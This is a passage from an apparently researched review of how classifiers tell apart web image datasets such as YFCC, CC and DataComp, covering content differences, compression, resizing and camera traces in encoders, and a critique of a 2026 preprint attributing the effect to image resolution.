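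A list of objects cannot describe an activity or a style, so the team also analysed the long captions. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, to find five groups per dataset. Three of the five for YFCC concerned outdoor scenes, while those for CC and DataComp included the words "logo" and "design". The team also gave the language model GPT-4o batches of 360 captions, asked it for patterns that set each dataset apart, and had it condense the answers from ten rounds.

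| Dataset | Frequent phrases in the captions | Features in GPT-4o's summary |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | people, group, wearing | Group activities, busy streets, quiet landscapes |
| CC | room, dining table | Orderly indoor and outdoor scenes, formal gatherings, clothing, art |
| DataComp | white background | Single products or objects, close-ups, plain backgrounds |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B produced similar summaries. The team then asked LLaVA whether five such features appeared in the images themselves, and its answers agreed with the summaries. This check was not independent, because LLaVA had also written the captions that the summaries were based on.

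GPT-4o could also identify the source of captions to some extent. Zeng and colleagues gave it 120 labelled captions from each dataset, calling the datasets "distribution 1", "2" and "3" so that it could not use anything it already knew about them. It then named the correct source for 52.9% of 480 new captions. The standard deviation due to sampling is about 2.3 points, so this is clearly better than the one third expected by chance. The text model trained on the full set of captions reached 66.1%, which shows that the captions contained more information about their source than GPT-4o drew from 360 examples. The test dates from May 2024, and current models might do better.

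In 2026 Saleknia and Sabokrou reached a similar description using a different method. They grouped YCD images by the similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings, without using the dataset names, then matched each group to a dataset and looked at the correctly grouped images. Among these, the CC images showed mainly people, interiors and clothing, the DataComp images resembled commercial stock photographs of single objects, and the YFCC images showed landscapes, streets and vehicles.

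To measure this, they wrote three short descriptions for each theme and used CLIP to find the best match among the nine for each image. The best match came from the expected theme for 86% of images from CC, 84% from DataComp and 86% from YFCC. These figures exaggerate the contrast between the whole datasets because the sample contained only images that had already fallen into the right group, and they had inspected those same images before writing the descriptions.

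The two studies disagree about people. Zeng and colleagues found them typical of YFCC, as did six of Liu and He's volunteers, while Saleknia and Sabokrou associate them with CC. The method may explain the difference. CLIP assigned only one description to each picture, so a crowd in a street could count as "street, building" instead of "man, woman". Zeng's team got a more detailed answer by applying VisDiff, a program that compares two sets of images and proposes differences in words, to each pair of datasets. CC has more pictures centred on people than DataComp does, and YFCC has more people interacting or playing sport outdoors than CC does.

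### How collection and filtering produced these profiles

Some of these differences come from the sources of the pictures. YFCC's outdoor scenes and groups of people reflect what Flickr users choose to upload. CC and DataComp were collected from web pages in general, where many images are advertisements, product photos and graphics. None of the CC filters that Changpinyo and colleagues describe targets logos or drawings, so such images could remain in the dataset.

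DataComp's filters probably made its pictures simpler. Gadre and colleagues grouped the candidate images by similarity and kept only the groups that were the closest match for at least one ImageNet training image. They also required a CLIP score in the top 30%. ImageNet's pictures tend to centre on one object, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that this explains why DataComp's pictures contain the fewest kinds of object.

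They also suggest that the CLIP score favours pictures containing text, because CLIP can match printed words to the caption. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) provides some support. It selected a different subset of DataComp's candidates using CLIP scores for mirrored images, in which printed words are harder to read. Samples found only in the new subset contained visibly less text than samples found only in the official one. This was a comparison by eye, and the two selection methods differed in other ways.

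These explanations are plausible, but Zeng and colleagues did not test them. A direct test would compare DataComp's candidates before and after each filter, since all of them come from the same crawl. Gadre and colleagues favoured this combination of filters because models trained on the resulting data performed well on most of their benchmarks, which does not require the data to be a representative sample of the web.

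### Images from generators trained on each dataset

Developers increasingly train models on generated images, so it matters whether these images carry the same signatures as real ones. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to turn random noise into images, on each of the three datasets. The models received no captions or other instructions. A new classifier trained on their output matched 77.6% of images to the right generator, not far below the 82.0% of real images matched to the right dataset.

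The team concludes that generated images inherit the bias of the training data. This is likely, but the experiment does not fully establish it. Each generator has its own weights and may leave its own traces in the pixels, even if all three share the same design and training procedure. One could test for this by training three generators on three random parts of one dataset. If a classifier could still tell their images apart, some of the 77.6% accuracy would reflect the generators rather than the data. Another check would be to train the classifier only on real images and test it on generated ones.

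A second experiment avoids the problem by using a single generator, SDXL-Turbo, for all three datasets. It generated an image from each of the short captions that LLaVA had written. The files had the same origin and format, so only the captions could carry information about the source. A classifier trained on these images was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on the captions themselves. The captions therefore produced visible differences in the images, although some information was lost in turning text into images.

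Web text shows the same pattern, and researchers have tested more strictly whether models inherit it. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to tell apart C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections made from Common Crawl with similar filters. It was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered this to 72.4%, and a method that only counts words scored 63.5%, so both formatting and vocabulary help identify the source. On C4 and FineWeb alone, the classifier's accuracy was about 87%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Mansour and Heckel then took three language models, each trained by its developers on a different web dataset, and had them generate text from a single starting token (a word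 or part of a word). A classifier trained only on the original datasets named the right source for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of the original ones. It had seen no model output in training, so it must have relied on patterns the models had learned from their data rather than on quirks of the models themselves.

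## Traces of compression, resizing and cameras

Cameras and software leave regular patterns in an image's pixels that viewers rarely notice. Investigators in image forensics, the study of where a picture came from and whether someone altered it, were using these patterns about two decades before the dispute over Liu and He's result. Some of the patterns disappear when a program crops or resizes an image for a neural network, but others remain.

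### JPEG compression

A program that saves a JPEG first separates brightness from colour and often stores the colour at half the resolution, which is called chroma subsampling. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine chequerboard. The amount of one pattern in a block is a frequency coefficient. The program divides each coefficient by a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings, and stores only the nearest whole number. Software that opens the file multiplies that number by the step size.

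With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 in the opened image, because 37/10 = 3.7 rounds to 4. With a step of 16, it becomes 32, because 37/16 ≈ 2.3 rounds to 2. One value is weak evidence of the step, but an image has thousands of blocks. If the coefficient for one pattern is a multiple of 10 in every block, the step was probably 10. A website that compresses every upload at the same setting therefore gives all its pictures the same spacing between coefficient values.

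Saving an image again at another setting does not necessarily erase the traces of the first save. Saving the step-10 image again with a step of 6 changes the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 to 0, 12, 18, 30, 42, 48 and 60. The multiples 6, 24, 36 and 54 are missing, although an image saved only once with a step of 6 would contain them. If the step of 6 comes first and the step of 10 second, no multiple of 10 is missing, but some are unusually common, because 10, 20, 40 and 50 each come from two of the earlier values, while 30 and 60 each come from only one. Rounding to whole pixel values between the two saves blurs both patterns slightly.

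### Resizing

Software enlarges an image by adding pixels between the existing ones. Doubling a row with brightness values 10, 20 and 40 by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, where each added pixel is the average of its two neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in an untouched photograph are also similar, but they don't follow this exact pattern at every second pixel. Other scales and interpolation methods use different weights, which also tend to repeat at regular intervals.

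Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, used these correlations to find resized or rotated parts of an image. *On the Role of Differentiation for Resampling Detection* (2012) describes their method as a search for pixels that all correlate with their neighbours in the same way. The weights that predict a pixel from its neighbours are unknown at first, so the program repeatedly estimates which pixels the current weights predict well, then recalculates the weights from those pixels. This produces a map of how likely each pixel is to share the same correlation with its neighbours, and a regular pattern in the map is a sign of resizing. Popescu and Farid demonstrated the method on uncompressed images and on lightly compressed JPEG and GIF files. Stronger compression changes the pixel values more and can hide the correlations.

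Resizing also leaves a trace in the amount of fine detail. A row of 128 pixels can hold at most 64 alternations of light and dark. Enlarging it to 256 pixels makes room for 128, but interpolation adds no real detail, so the finer half of the range stays nearly empty. A row of 500 pixels reduced to 256 can fill the whole range. The image that started out small is therefore softer, although both now have the same dimensions. Resizing also changes the width of JPEG's 8-pixel blocks, to 16 pixels in the enlarged image and about 4 in the reduced one. Saleknia and Sabokrou argued in 2026 that traces of image size like these are the main cue in the YCD task.

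### Cameras

The pixels of a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to the same light. A pixel that reads 1% too high does so in every picture, and these small errors form a fixed pattern for each sensor. To estimate the pattern, an investigator extracts the noise from many photographs taken with the camera and averages it. The random noise and any remaining image content largely cancel, but the fixed pattern remains. The investigator then measures how strongly this pattern correlates with the noise in a photograph of unknown origin.

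Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan tested this in 2005 on several thousand images from nine cameras, including two of the same model, and identified the right camera every time. They reported that the method was also reliable after JPEG compression, resizing or both. Their journal article, *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, followed in 2006.

Colour reconstruction leaves another trace. Each element of a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and the elements are arranged in repeating 2 × 2 blocks of one red, one blue and two green. The camera's software calculates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are interpolated. This creates correlations like those from resizing, which vary with the software. Cameras also differ in how they sharpen, remove noise and adjust contrast.

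Sensor noise probably doesn't explain the accuracy on YCD. Its pattern is different for each camera, and a web dataset contains pictures from a great many cameras, so a network would have to learn a separate pattern for each one. Random cropping in training would also keep shifting those patterns. Processing that many cameras share is a more plausible cue, since most of the common cameras in YFCC are single-lens reflex models.

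### Which traces survive

The table shows how reprocessing an image affects each trace. The entries on sensor noise after re-saving and shrinking come from the 2005 tests, and the rest follow from how the traces arise.

| Trace | Cropping | Re-saving as JPEG | Blur | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG coefficient spacing | Survives, but the blocks may start at a different pixel | Often survives as gaps or uneven counts | Mostly lost | Exact spacing lost, but faint block edges may remain |
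| Correlations from resizing | Survive | Survive light compression | Partly hidden | Mixed with the traces of the new resizing |
| Softness of an enlarged image | Survives | Mostly survives | Hidden if all images become equally soft | Lost at the original size or below |
| Sensor noise | Survives, but its position on the sensor must be found | Still identified cameras reliably | Weakened | Still identified cameras reliably, but strong shrinking averages it away |
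| Colour reconstruction | Survives | Weakened, especially by chroma subsampling | Weakened | Mostly lost at half size |

None of these operations removes every trace. Re-saving an image as PNG removes no traces, because PNG preserves every pixel exactly, including the changes from an earlier JPEG save.

This is a problem for one of the checks in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026). Researchers saved photographs and generated images as PNG files, reloaded them and compared their CLIP embeddings with the originals'. The embeddings were identical, and the paper concludes that compression does not explain why CLIP separates the two kinds of image. But saving an image as PNG leaves its pixels unchanged, so the embeddings would be identical whether or not CLIP uses compression traces. A better check would compress both kinds of image again at the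 same low quality.

### How much encoders retain about processing

A trace that survives in the pixels may still be absent from a network's output. Ramos and colleagues tested this on 47 frozen encoders: 24 image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP, 11 supervised models trained to name the objects in ImageNet, and 12 self-supervised models such as DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3.

Ramos and colleagues processed images from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. They processed each training image with a randomly chosen setting and trained a linear probe to predict that setting from the image's embedding.

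| Property | Settings | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | α = 1, 2 or 4 | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Half, original or double width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box, with a size change of up to 20% | 25% |

The sharpened image is αI + (1 − α)·blur(I), where I is the original. With α = 1 the image stays the same. With α = 2 the formula becomes I + (I − blur(I)), which adds the detail that blurring would remove, and with α = 4 it adds that detail three times.

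On ImageNet, some image-text models predicted JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. The interpolation method was the hardest property to predict, but the best image-text and supervised models were still well above chance. An image-text model with a ConvNeXt architecture was the most accurate for all four properties. Many supervised models also did well, mostly those based on ConvNeXt, and self-supervised models generally did worst.

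The processing settings were assigned at random, so the content of the pictures cannot explain the result. Each encoder received images at its usual input size, typically after resizing and a central crop, so a halved image and a doubled one had the same dimensions when they reached it. A linear classifier could still find traces of the earlier processing in the embedding.

The experiment behind the 80% figure used a few distinct settings and applied the chosen one just before the encoder's own preprocessing. An ordinary web image may have gone through a camera, an editing program and several websites, so the figure does not show how well a probe could reconstruct such an image's history. Dataset classification is easier in one respect, because a network needs only to find a difference between collections, not to identify the exact setting.

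### Cameras and masked photographs

Researchers cannot randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so the effect of image content is harder to rule out. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs, taken between January 2000 and August 2024, that still had their Exif data, the record of camera and settings stored in the file. They included at most ten pictures per photographer per month, and no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test data.

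Cameras and settings still correlate with what is photographed. For example, Ramos and colleagues note that night photographs may need a higher sensor sensitivity (ISO), so a probe could seem to detect the setting when it only distinguishes night from day. To prevent this, they masked the middle 95% of each image. If the mask is a square in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the visible frame is only about three pixels wide. With this masking, the encoders could no longer support object recognition on ImageNet.

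The probe then predicted which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, where chance accuracy is 11.1%. Its accuracy was above 20% with every image-text model, above 25% with many and above 30% with some. It stayed below 20% with some supervised models and did not exceed 30% with any self-supervised model. For some other camera properties, however, a self-supervised model did best.

These results show that the embeddings contain information related to the camera, but masking does not remove all content. A narrow frame can still be dark, blue or green, and a network can tell night from day without recognising any of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. Camera properties were easier to predict with less masking, which Ramos and colleagues take as a sign that content and camera are linked in these photographs.

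The masking procedure also affected the comparison between types of encoder. In their paper for the ICCV 2025 conference, Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of the image, and self-supervised models recovered much less about the camera than most image-text models. The gap narrowed when they later gave all encoders the same resizing and cropping, and applied the mask after the crop instead of before it.

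The order of masking and cropping matters because many encoders first reduce an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and then keep only the central 224 × 224 pixels, about 77% of the area of a square image. If a mask already covers the central 90%, the crop removes everything still visible. This probably explains part of the gap in the conference version, so the later results are more reliable.

Another test used whole images and measured how many of an embedding's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or non-smartphone. The share was 70.0% for the CLIP model in the comparison, 59.0% for SigLIP, 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. The gap between CLIP and SigLIP shows that image-text models can differ widely. Because the images were not masked, some of this clustering may come from what people photograph with their phones.

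### The 730 pairs of photographs

Ramos and colleagues controlled for content more directly by taking 730 pairs of photographs. For each pair, they photographed the same object or scene from the same angle with a smartphone and an older digital camera. They used no flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic. Nearly all the smartphone pictures came from models released in 2018 or later, and the digital cameras dated from 2014 or earlier.

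The task was to compare embeddings to match a photograph with one of the same scene taken by the other type of camera. In one version of the task, the wrong answers also came from that other type, and in the second they came from the same type as the query. Because every scene had been photographed with both types of camera, the wrong answers could show the same scenes in both versions while the camera changed.

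All 47 encoders were less accurate when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type, and the difference was largest for image-text models. One model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to below 85%. In these additional errors, a photograph of something else was more similar to the query than a photograph of the same thing, apparently because of the camera.

This is stronger evidence than the masked photographs, but it does not isolate sensor noise or any other invisible trace, because phones and older cameras can also differ visibly in colour, contrast and depth of field.

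### When processing agrees or conflicts with the object

For object recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the training images whose embeddings are most similar to the test image's. They used ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist. The researchers compared five ways of assigning the processing settings.

Which images share a JPEG setting can change the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test image has a similarity of 0.60 to the most similar image of its own class and 0.55 to the most similar image of another class, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.08. If only the image from the other class shares the test image's setting, its similarity rises to 0.63 and it becomes the closer match.

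| Setup | Images of the same class | Images of other classes | Similarities in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same setting as the test image | Same setting | 0.68 against 0.63 |
| All different | Different setting | Different setting | 0.60 against 0.55 |
| Processing agrees with the object | Same setting | Different setting | 0.68 against 0.55 |
| Processing conflicts with the object | Different setting | Same setting | 0.60 against 0.63 |
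| Random | Random setting | Random setting | About 0.68 against 0.63 |

Only the conflicting setup changes the answer in this example. When all the training images differ from the test image in the same way, every similarity falls by the same amount, so their order stays the same. With random settings and many training images, both classes are likely to include close matches that share the test image's setting.

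The results followed this pattern. Ramos and colleagues plotted the accuracies instead of printing the values, and described the changes by type of encoder:

- Image-text models changed most. Their accuracy rose when processing agreed with the object and fell when it conflicted.
- Some supervised models also changed considerably, mainly those based on ConvNeXt.
- Self-supervised models changed least.

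JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the interpolation method had almost none. With random settings, or with one different setting for all training images, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. A standard robustness test compresses the test images and leaves the training images unchanged. This resembles the second condition, so the test could miss most of the effect.

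Ramos and colleagues illustrate the effect with one query image and one of the most affected models, an image-text model based on ConvNeXt. In the baseline, four of the image's ten nearest neighbours had the right label. That number rose to eight when JPEG compression agreed with the object and fell to two when it conflicted.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) report less sensitivity in supervised models they trained on generated images of ImageNet's classes. The models' accuracy differed between the agreeing and conflicting setups by 2.0 percentage points for JPEG compression and 6.1 for resizing. They describe these differences as comparable to those from training on the original ImageNet.

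The agreeing and conflicting setups are extreme because they require a separate training set for every test image, with all the other classes processed differently from the correct one. Ramos and colleagues present them as corner cases that could arise for particular images. Accuracy with random settings was close to the baseline, which suggests that ordinary mixtures of settings cause little harm.

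*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that differences in JPEG quality that people can hardly see can change the order of closely ranked vision-language models. It tested the models on images in which a drawn marker shows what a question is about, and compared JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90 with the default. The paper recommends using a standard quality or lossless files.

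### Weak augmentation as an explanation

Like MoCo v3, DINOv2 learns to match versions of the same image altered by methods such as random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale. A network can do this by ignoring the properties these alterations change, such as sharpness and colour processing. Image-text models usually train without such strong alterations. Ramos and colleagues suggested that this is why these models retain more traces.

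They tested the idea by training a CLIP-style model on a captioned subset of YFCC, with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale and blur. They also continued training an existing model both ways. In both experiments, augmentation greatly reduced how well a probe could predict the processing and how much the processing affected object recognition. It also tended to reduce camera traces, but by less and not consistently.

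This is good evidence that stronger augmentation reduces the traces, at least for the one architecture and one collection tested. It does not establish that weak augmentation explains the differences among the 47 encoders, which also vary in training data, size and architecture. SigLIP is an exception, because it trains without heavy augmentation but retains less information about JPEG compression than other image-text models. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this and call for further investigation.

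### Links between processing and labels

The augmentation tests do not show why a network would retain traces of compression. Stojnić and colleagues propose that the traces help it predict labels or captions, because pictures of different subjects tend to be processed differently. In a set of about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

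To test this, they defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They trained a ResNet-50 on images of which a chosen share had been compressed with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. When the settings were unrelated to the classes, a probe could predict an image's setting hardly better than chance, but it became more accurate as the link grew stronger. Its accuracy also rose for resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although the experimenters had changed only the compression. The network had apparently become more sensitive to low-level detail in general.

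This is strong evidence that such a link can cause a network to retain traces. It is less clear how much of existing encoders' sensitivity comes from this, because the natural links between JPEG settings and ImageNet's classes are weak. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They found 0.047 for the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the full version with about 21,000. The usual formula would give about 0.03 and 0.04 even if settings and classes were unrelated, because random variation across so many classes looks like a weak association. Models trained on the larger version retained more traces, but they had also learned from more images and more classes.

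Stojnić and colleagues trained image-text models on three sets of 6.4 million web images in which camera and topic were linked weakly, normally or strongly. Camera type interfered most with finding matching photographs in models trained on the strongly linked set. The strength of the link was less clearly related to how well a probe could predict the camera settings.

These findings suggest that self-supervised models may also retain less because they have no labels that processing could help to predict. Both explanations may be right. Stojnić and colleagues also varied the augmentation used to train a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. Adding blur noticeably reduced the model's sensitivity to processing but hardly changed its sensitivity to camera properties. Adding colour changes, greyscale and blur together reduced both by a large factor.

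A network can detect these traces even if its final output discards them. Stojnić and colleagues placed probes after each of ResNet-50's five blocks and found that they could predict the processing well after only two blocks. In the model trained on ordinary ImageNet, the probes' accuracy peaked after the third block and then fell. When the training data linked JPEG settings to classes, accuracy kept rising through the last block. Such traces also help identify an image's source when the datasets differ in their processing, so a network trained for that task may also keep them.

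## The 2026 challenge: does the classifier read image resolution?

In April 2026 Saleknia and Sabokrou argued that networks recognise web-scale datasets mainly by resolution artifacts, the traces of an image's original size that remain after resizing. They accept that the datasets also differ in content, but think the difference is far smaller than an accuracy of about 84% suggests. They were suspicious because Liu and He had found that people scored only 45.4% on the YCD task, while a network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. If the task required understanding pictures, such a small network should not beat people.

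Their paper is a preprint. By October 2026 it seemed to have no journal version, published reply or independent replication, and its data and code were available only on request. The two studies it disputes appeared at peer-reviewed machine learning conferences, Zeng and colleagues' at NeurIPS 2024 and Liu and He's at ICLR 2025.

### Image sizes and errors

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on 10,000 images per dataset and tested them on 15,000. All three had already learned to recognise ImageNet's objects. They scored between 84.2% and 86.5% on YCD, and between 68.0% and 69.9% on the five-way task with WIT and LAION, where chance is 20%.

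To compare image sizes, they averaged the height and width of each image. The three YCD datasets had clearly different distributions. DataComp was the most common source of images around 100 pixels, CC was more common at 640, and YFCC's sizes fell in a narrow range. This is partly because Changpinyo and colleagues kept only images larger than 400 pixels when they collected CC. A network that could detect that an image was originally 100 pixels wide could therefore rule out CC.

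Most of the misclassified images had sizes found in more than one dataset. The three networks also made similar mistakes, which Saleknia and Sabokrou take as a sign that all three had learned the same cue.

Neither observation identifies that cue. Most images may have sizes that several datasets share, in which case most errors would occur at those sizes even if size played no role. A plot of the error rate at each size would avoid this problem. Size may also be linked to content, for example if small files are more often product pictures. The similar mistakes involved confusing DataComp with LAION, which have similar image sizes but also share a source and a filtering method. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

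It would have helped to train a classifier on only the width and height of each original file, a test Saleknia and Sabokrou do not report. If it scored 50%, size alone could not explain an accuracy of 84%, but if it scored 85%, size could in principle explain everything. They print nine YFCC and CC images at their relative sizes and remark that telling the datasets apart becomes almost trivial. But a network receives all its images at the same size, so it has to infer the original size from traces in the pixels.

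### Meaningless textures at two sizes

For a more direct test, Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to generate textures that show nothing recognisable, 1,000 at 100 × 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 × 640. They then gave the textures to the networks trained on real YCD images. The table shows how many textures each network assigned to each dataset.

| Network | Texture size | YFCC | CC | DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
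| ConvNeXt V2 | 100 | 80 | 112 | 808 |
| MViTv2 | 100 | 153 | 101 | 746 |
| EfficientViT | 100 | 102 | 67 | 831 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 640 | 264 | 510 | 226 |
| MViTv2 | 640 | 247 | 493 | 260 |
| EfficientViT | 640 | 196 | 571 | 233 |

Saleknia and Sabokrou's best evidence that the networks respond to an image's original size is the change in answers between the two texture sizes. From 100 to 640 pixels, the share assigned to DataComp fell from 75–83% to 23–26%, and the share assigned to CC rose from 7–11% to 49–57%. Both changes match the sizes of the real images. Saleknia and Sabokrou expected random answers because the textures have no content, but that is the wrong comparison, since a network may give the same answer to all textures just because they look alike.

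The two sets of textures may also have looked different. Saleknia and Sabokrou don't say whether they scaled the pattern with the image. If they didn't, and the grains were 2 pixels wide at both sizes, resizing to 224 pixels would make them about 4.5 pixels wide in the small texture and 0.7 in the large one. The small texture would then have broad smooth areas, which a network might associate with DataComp's plain backgrounds.

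The test also doesn't explain why YFCC was the easiest of the three datasets to recognise, because neither texture size was chosen to represent it. A fuller version would use many sizes and check whether the network's answers follow the datasets' real size distributions throughout. Textures also contain no objects or scenes, so the network has to use whatever cues remain. The test therefore shows that the network can use size, but not how much it relies on size when classifying photographs.

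### Resizing through 112 pixels and training on residuals

Saleknia and Sabokrou then changed the images in two ways. In one test, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 × 224. In the other, they tried to isolate the effect of resizing by resizing each image to 224 × 224, resizing it back to its original dimensions and subtracting the original. They trained networks on only these differences, which they call residual images.

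| Network | Ordinary images | Resized through 112 pixels | Residual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 70.91% | 88.46% |
| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 68.36% | 89.37% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 71.64% | 88.87% |

An image enlarged from 100 pixels is softer than one reduced from 640, but after the extra step through 112 pixels both are about equally soft. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 percentage points, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the networks had relied on the artifacts.

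But the step also discards three quarters of the pixels, which removes small objects, print and texture, so some of the drop may come from lost content. The small training set may also have contributed. When Liu and He reduced images to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes even more detail, accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, but they trained on a million images per dataset. It is also unclear whether Saleknia and Sabokrou retrained the networks on the softened images. If they did not, part of the drop would come from testing the networks on a kind of image absent from their training.

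After the extra step, accuracy was still 68–72%, more than twice chance level. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that the step does not remove every artifact, but the softness of enlarged images cannot account for much of the remaining accuracy. As with Liu and He's corruptions, the result does not show how much the original networks relied on the cue that the step removed.

Accuracy was higher on the residual images than on the ordinary images, but this is weaker support than it seems. The high accuracy does not come from resizing artifacts alone, because a residual contains everything that resizing removes, including fine detail of the objects in the picture. For example, if a row of 448 pixels alternates between brightness values of 0 and 200, shrinking it to 224 pixels averages each pair to 100, and enlarging it again gives 100 everywhere. Subtracting the original leaves alternating values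 of 100 and −100, so the stripes are still there. Edges, hair and small letters survive in the same way.

Residuals also reveal the original size much more clearly than ordinary inputs do. If an image is 100 pixels wide, the first step enlarges it and the second recovers the original almost exactly by shrinking it back, so the residual is nearly blank. The residual of a large photograph has strong edges. Saleknia and Sabokrou compute each residual from the original file, while the ordinary classifier receives only the 224 × 224 version, so the residual can contain information that the ordinary classifier never had. This may be why accuracy rose. Size and fine detail together are enough to identify the source with 88–89% accuracy, but the ordinary classifier may not have used them to reach its 84–87%.

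### Accuracy and the number of training images

Liu and He found that accuracy on new images rose with the number of training images and took this as a sign of semantic patterns. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest instead that more images give the network a better estimate of each dataset's distribution of image sizes. They plotted the sizes of 20, 200 and 2,000 CC images next to those of the full set, and the plot for 2,000 images matched the full distribution almost perfectly.

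This result counts against their explanation. If 2,000 images are enough to estimate the distribution, accuracy should improve little beyond 10,000. Yet in Liu and He's experiment it rose another 12 points between 10,000 and a million images per dataset. A revised argument could still work, because a network may need many images to learn to detect faint traces of image size in the pixels. But then the extra images would help by improving detection, and they could help a network detect content in the same way.

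### Clustering without dataset names

Saleknia and Sabokrou think removing artifacts one at a time cannot solve the problem, because a classifier trained on dataset names will use any cue that works. They call this the "Whac-a-Mole Dilemma". Their alternative is to group images by similarity without using the dataset names, then check whether the groups match the datasets.

They start with embeddings from DINOv2, because its training on altered versions of the same picture should make it less sensitive to an image's original size. UMAP reduces each embedding to 20 numbers while keeping similar images close together as far as possible. K-means then divides the images into as many clusters as there are datasets, assigning each image to the nearest cluster centre. Finally, they pair the clusters with the datasets in the way that gives the most correct answers, and report the share of correct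 answers as accuracy.

They compared this with two classifiers that used the same encoder but were trained on dataset names. One was a linear probe, and the other was a version of DINOv2 whose final stage they had fine-tuned, or trained further.

| Method | YCD (chance 33.3%) | Five datasets (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 46.95% | 31.47% |
| Linear probe | 66.91% | 48.89% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.67% | 70.36% |

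Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the clustering result as near chance and conclude that supervised classification overstates semantic bias "by an overwhelming margin". The YCD result is 13.6 points above chance, far too large a gap to be an accident with tens of thousands of images. The result is also close to the 45.4% that people scored, but Saleknia and Sabokrou rightly attach no importance to this.

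To check that the method can find groups when they exist, the researchers ran it on four standard datasets of scenes, actions, objects and pets. The clusters matched the labels with 70% to 84% accuracy. With the largest DINOv2 model, accuracy on CIFAR-10's object pictures rose from 82% to 96%, but on YCD it fell slightly, to 46.0%. Also on YCD, another encoder, ConvNeXt V2, gave 47.3%, other clustering algorithms gave 44.5% and 47.1%, and clustering the full embeddings without UMAP gave 40.0%.

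These checks rule out a weak encoder as the explanation for the low score. They do not show that the datasets have similar content.

### Why clusters can miss differences in content

Suppose dataset A contains outdoor pictures and dataset B contains indoor pictures, and each is half dogs and half cars. The background always shows which dataset a picture came from. But dogs look much more like other dogs than like cars, so grouping the pictures into two clusters will probably separate dogs from cars. Each cluster then contains equal numbers from A and B, and the accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

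A better encoder would not help, since it would only separate the dogs from the cars more cleanly. This may be why larger DINOv2 models improved the results on CIFAR-10 but not on YCD. CIFAR-10's labels name the kind of object, which is the main difference between its pictures, while a dataset name may correspond to a smaller difference within every kind of object. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, warn more generally that class labels may not match the clusters in the data.

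Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection and repeated the YCD test with 2 to 10 clusters. In the example, four clusters could separate outdoor dogs, indoor dogs, outdoor cars and indoor cars, and each would then contain images from only one dataset. To compare different numbers of clusters they used normalised mutual information (NMI):

NMI = 2I / (H(dataset) + H(cluster))

Here H measures the uncertainty about an image's dataset or cluster, and I is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the dataset. NMI is 0% if the clusters are statistically independent of the datasets and 100% if they match the datasets exactly.

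NMI was highest with two clusters, at 9.02%. It was 6.60% with three, stayed between 6.29% and 6.54% with four to nine, and reached 7.43% with ten.

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that NMI would have risen if the datasets differed in finer categories. But H(cluster) grows with the number of clusters, so NMI can stay flat while the clusters reveal more about the source. If the clusters are equally large, H(cluster) is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for three clusters and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for ten. The uncertainty about the dataset is always 1.58 bits. Solving for I gives

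three clusters: I = 0.0660 × (1.58 + 1.58)/2 ≈ 0.10 bits

ten clusters: I = 0.0743 × (1.58 + 3.32)/2 ≈ 0.18 bits

Ten clusters therefore contain about three quarters more information about the source than three, so the flat NMI does not show that finer categories add nothing. Even with ten clusters, the amount is small compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify every source. The exact figures depend on cluster sizes, which Saleknia and Sabokrou do not report.

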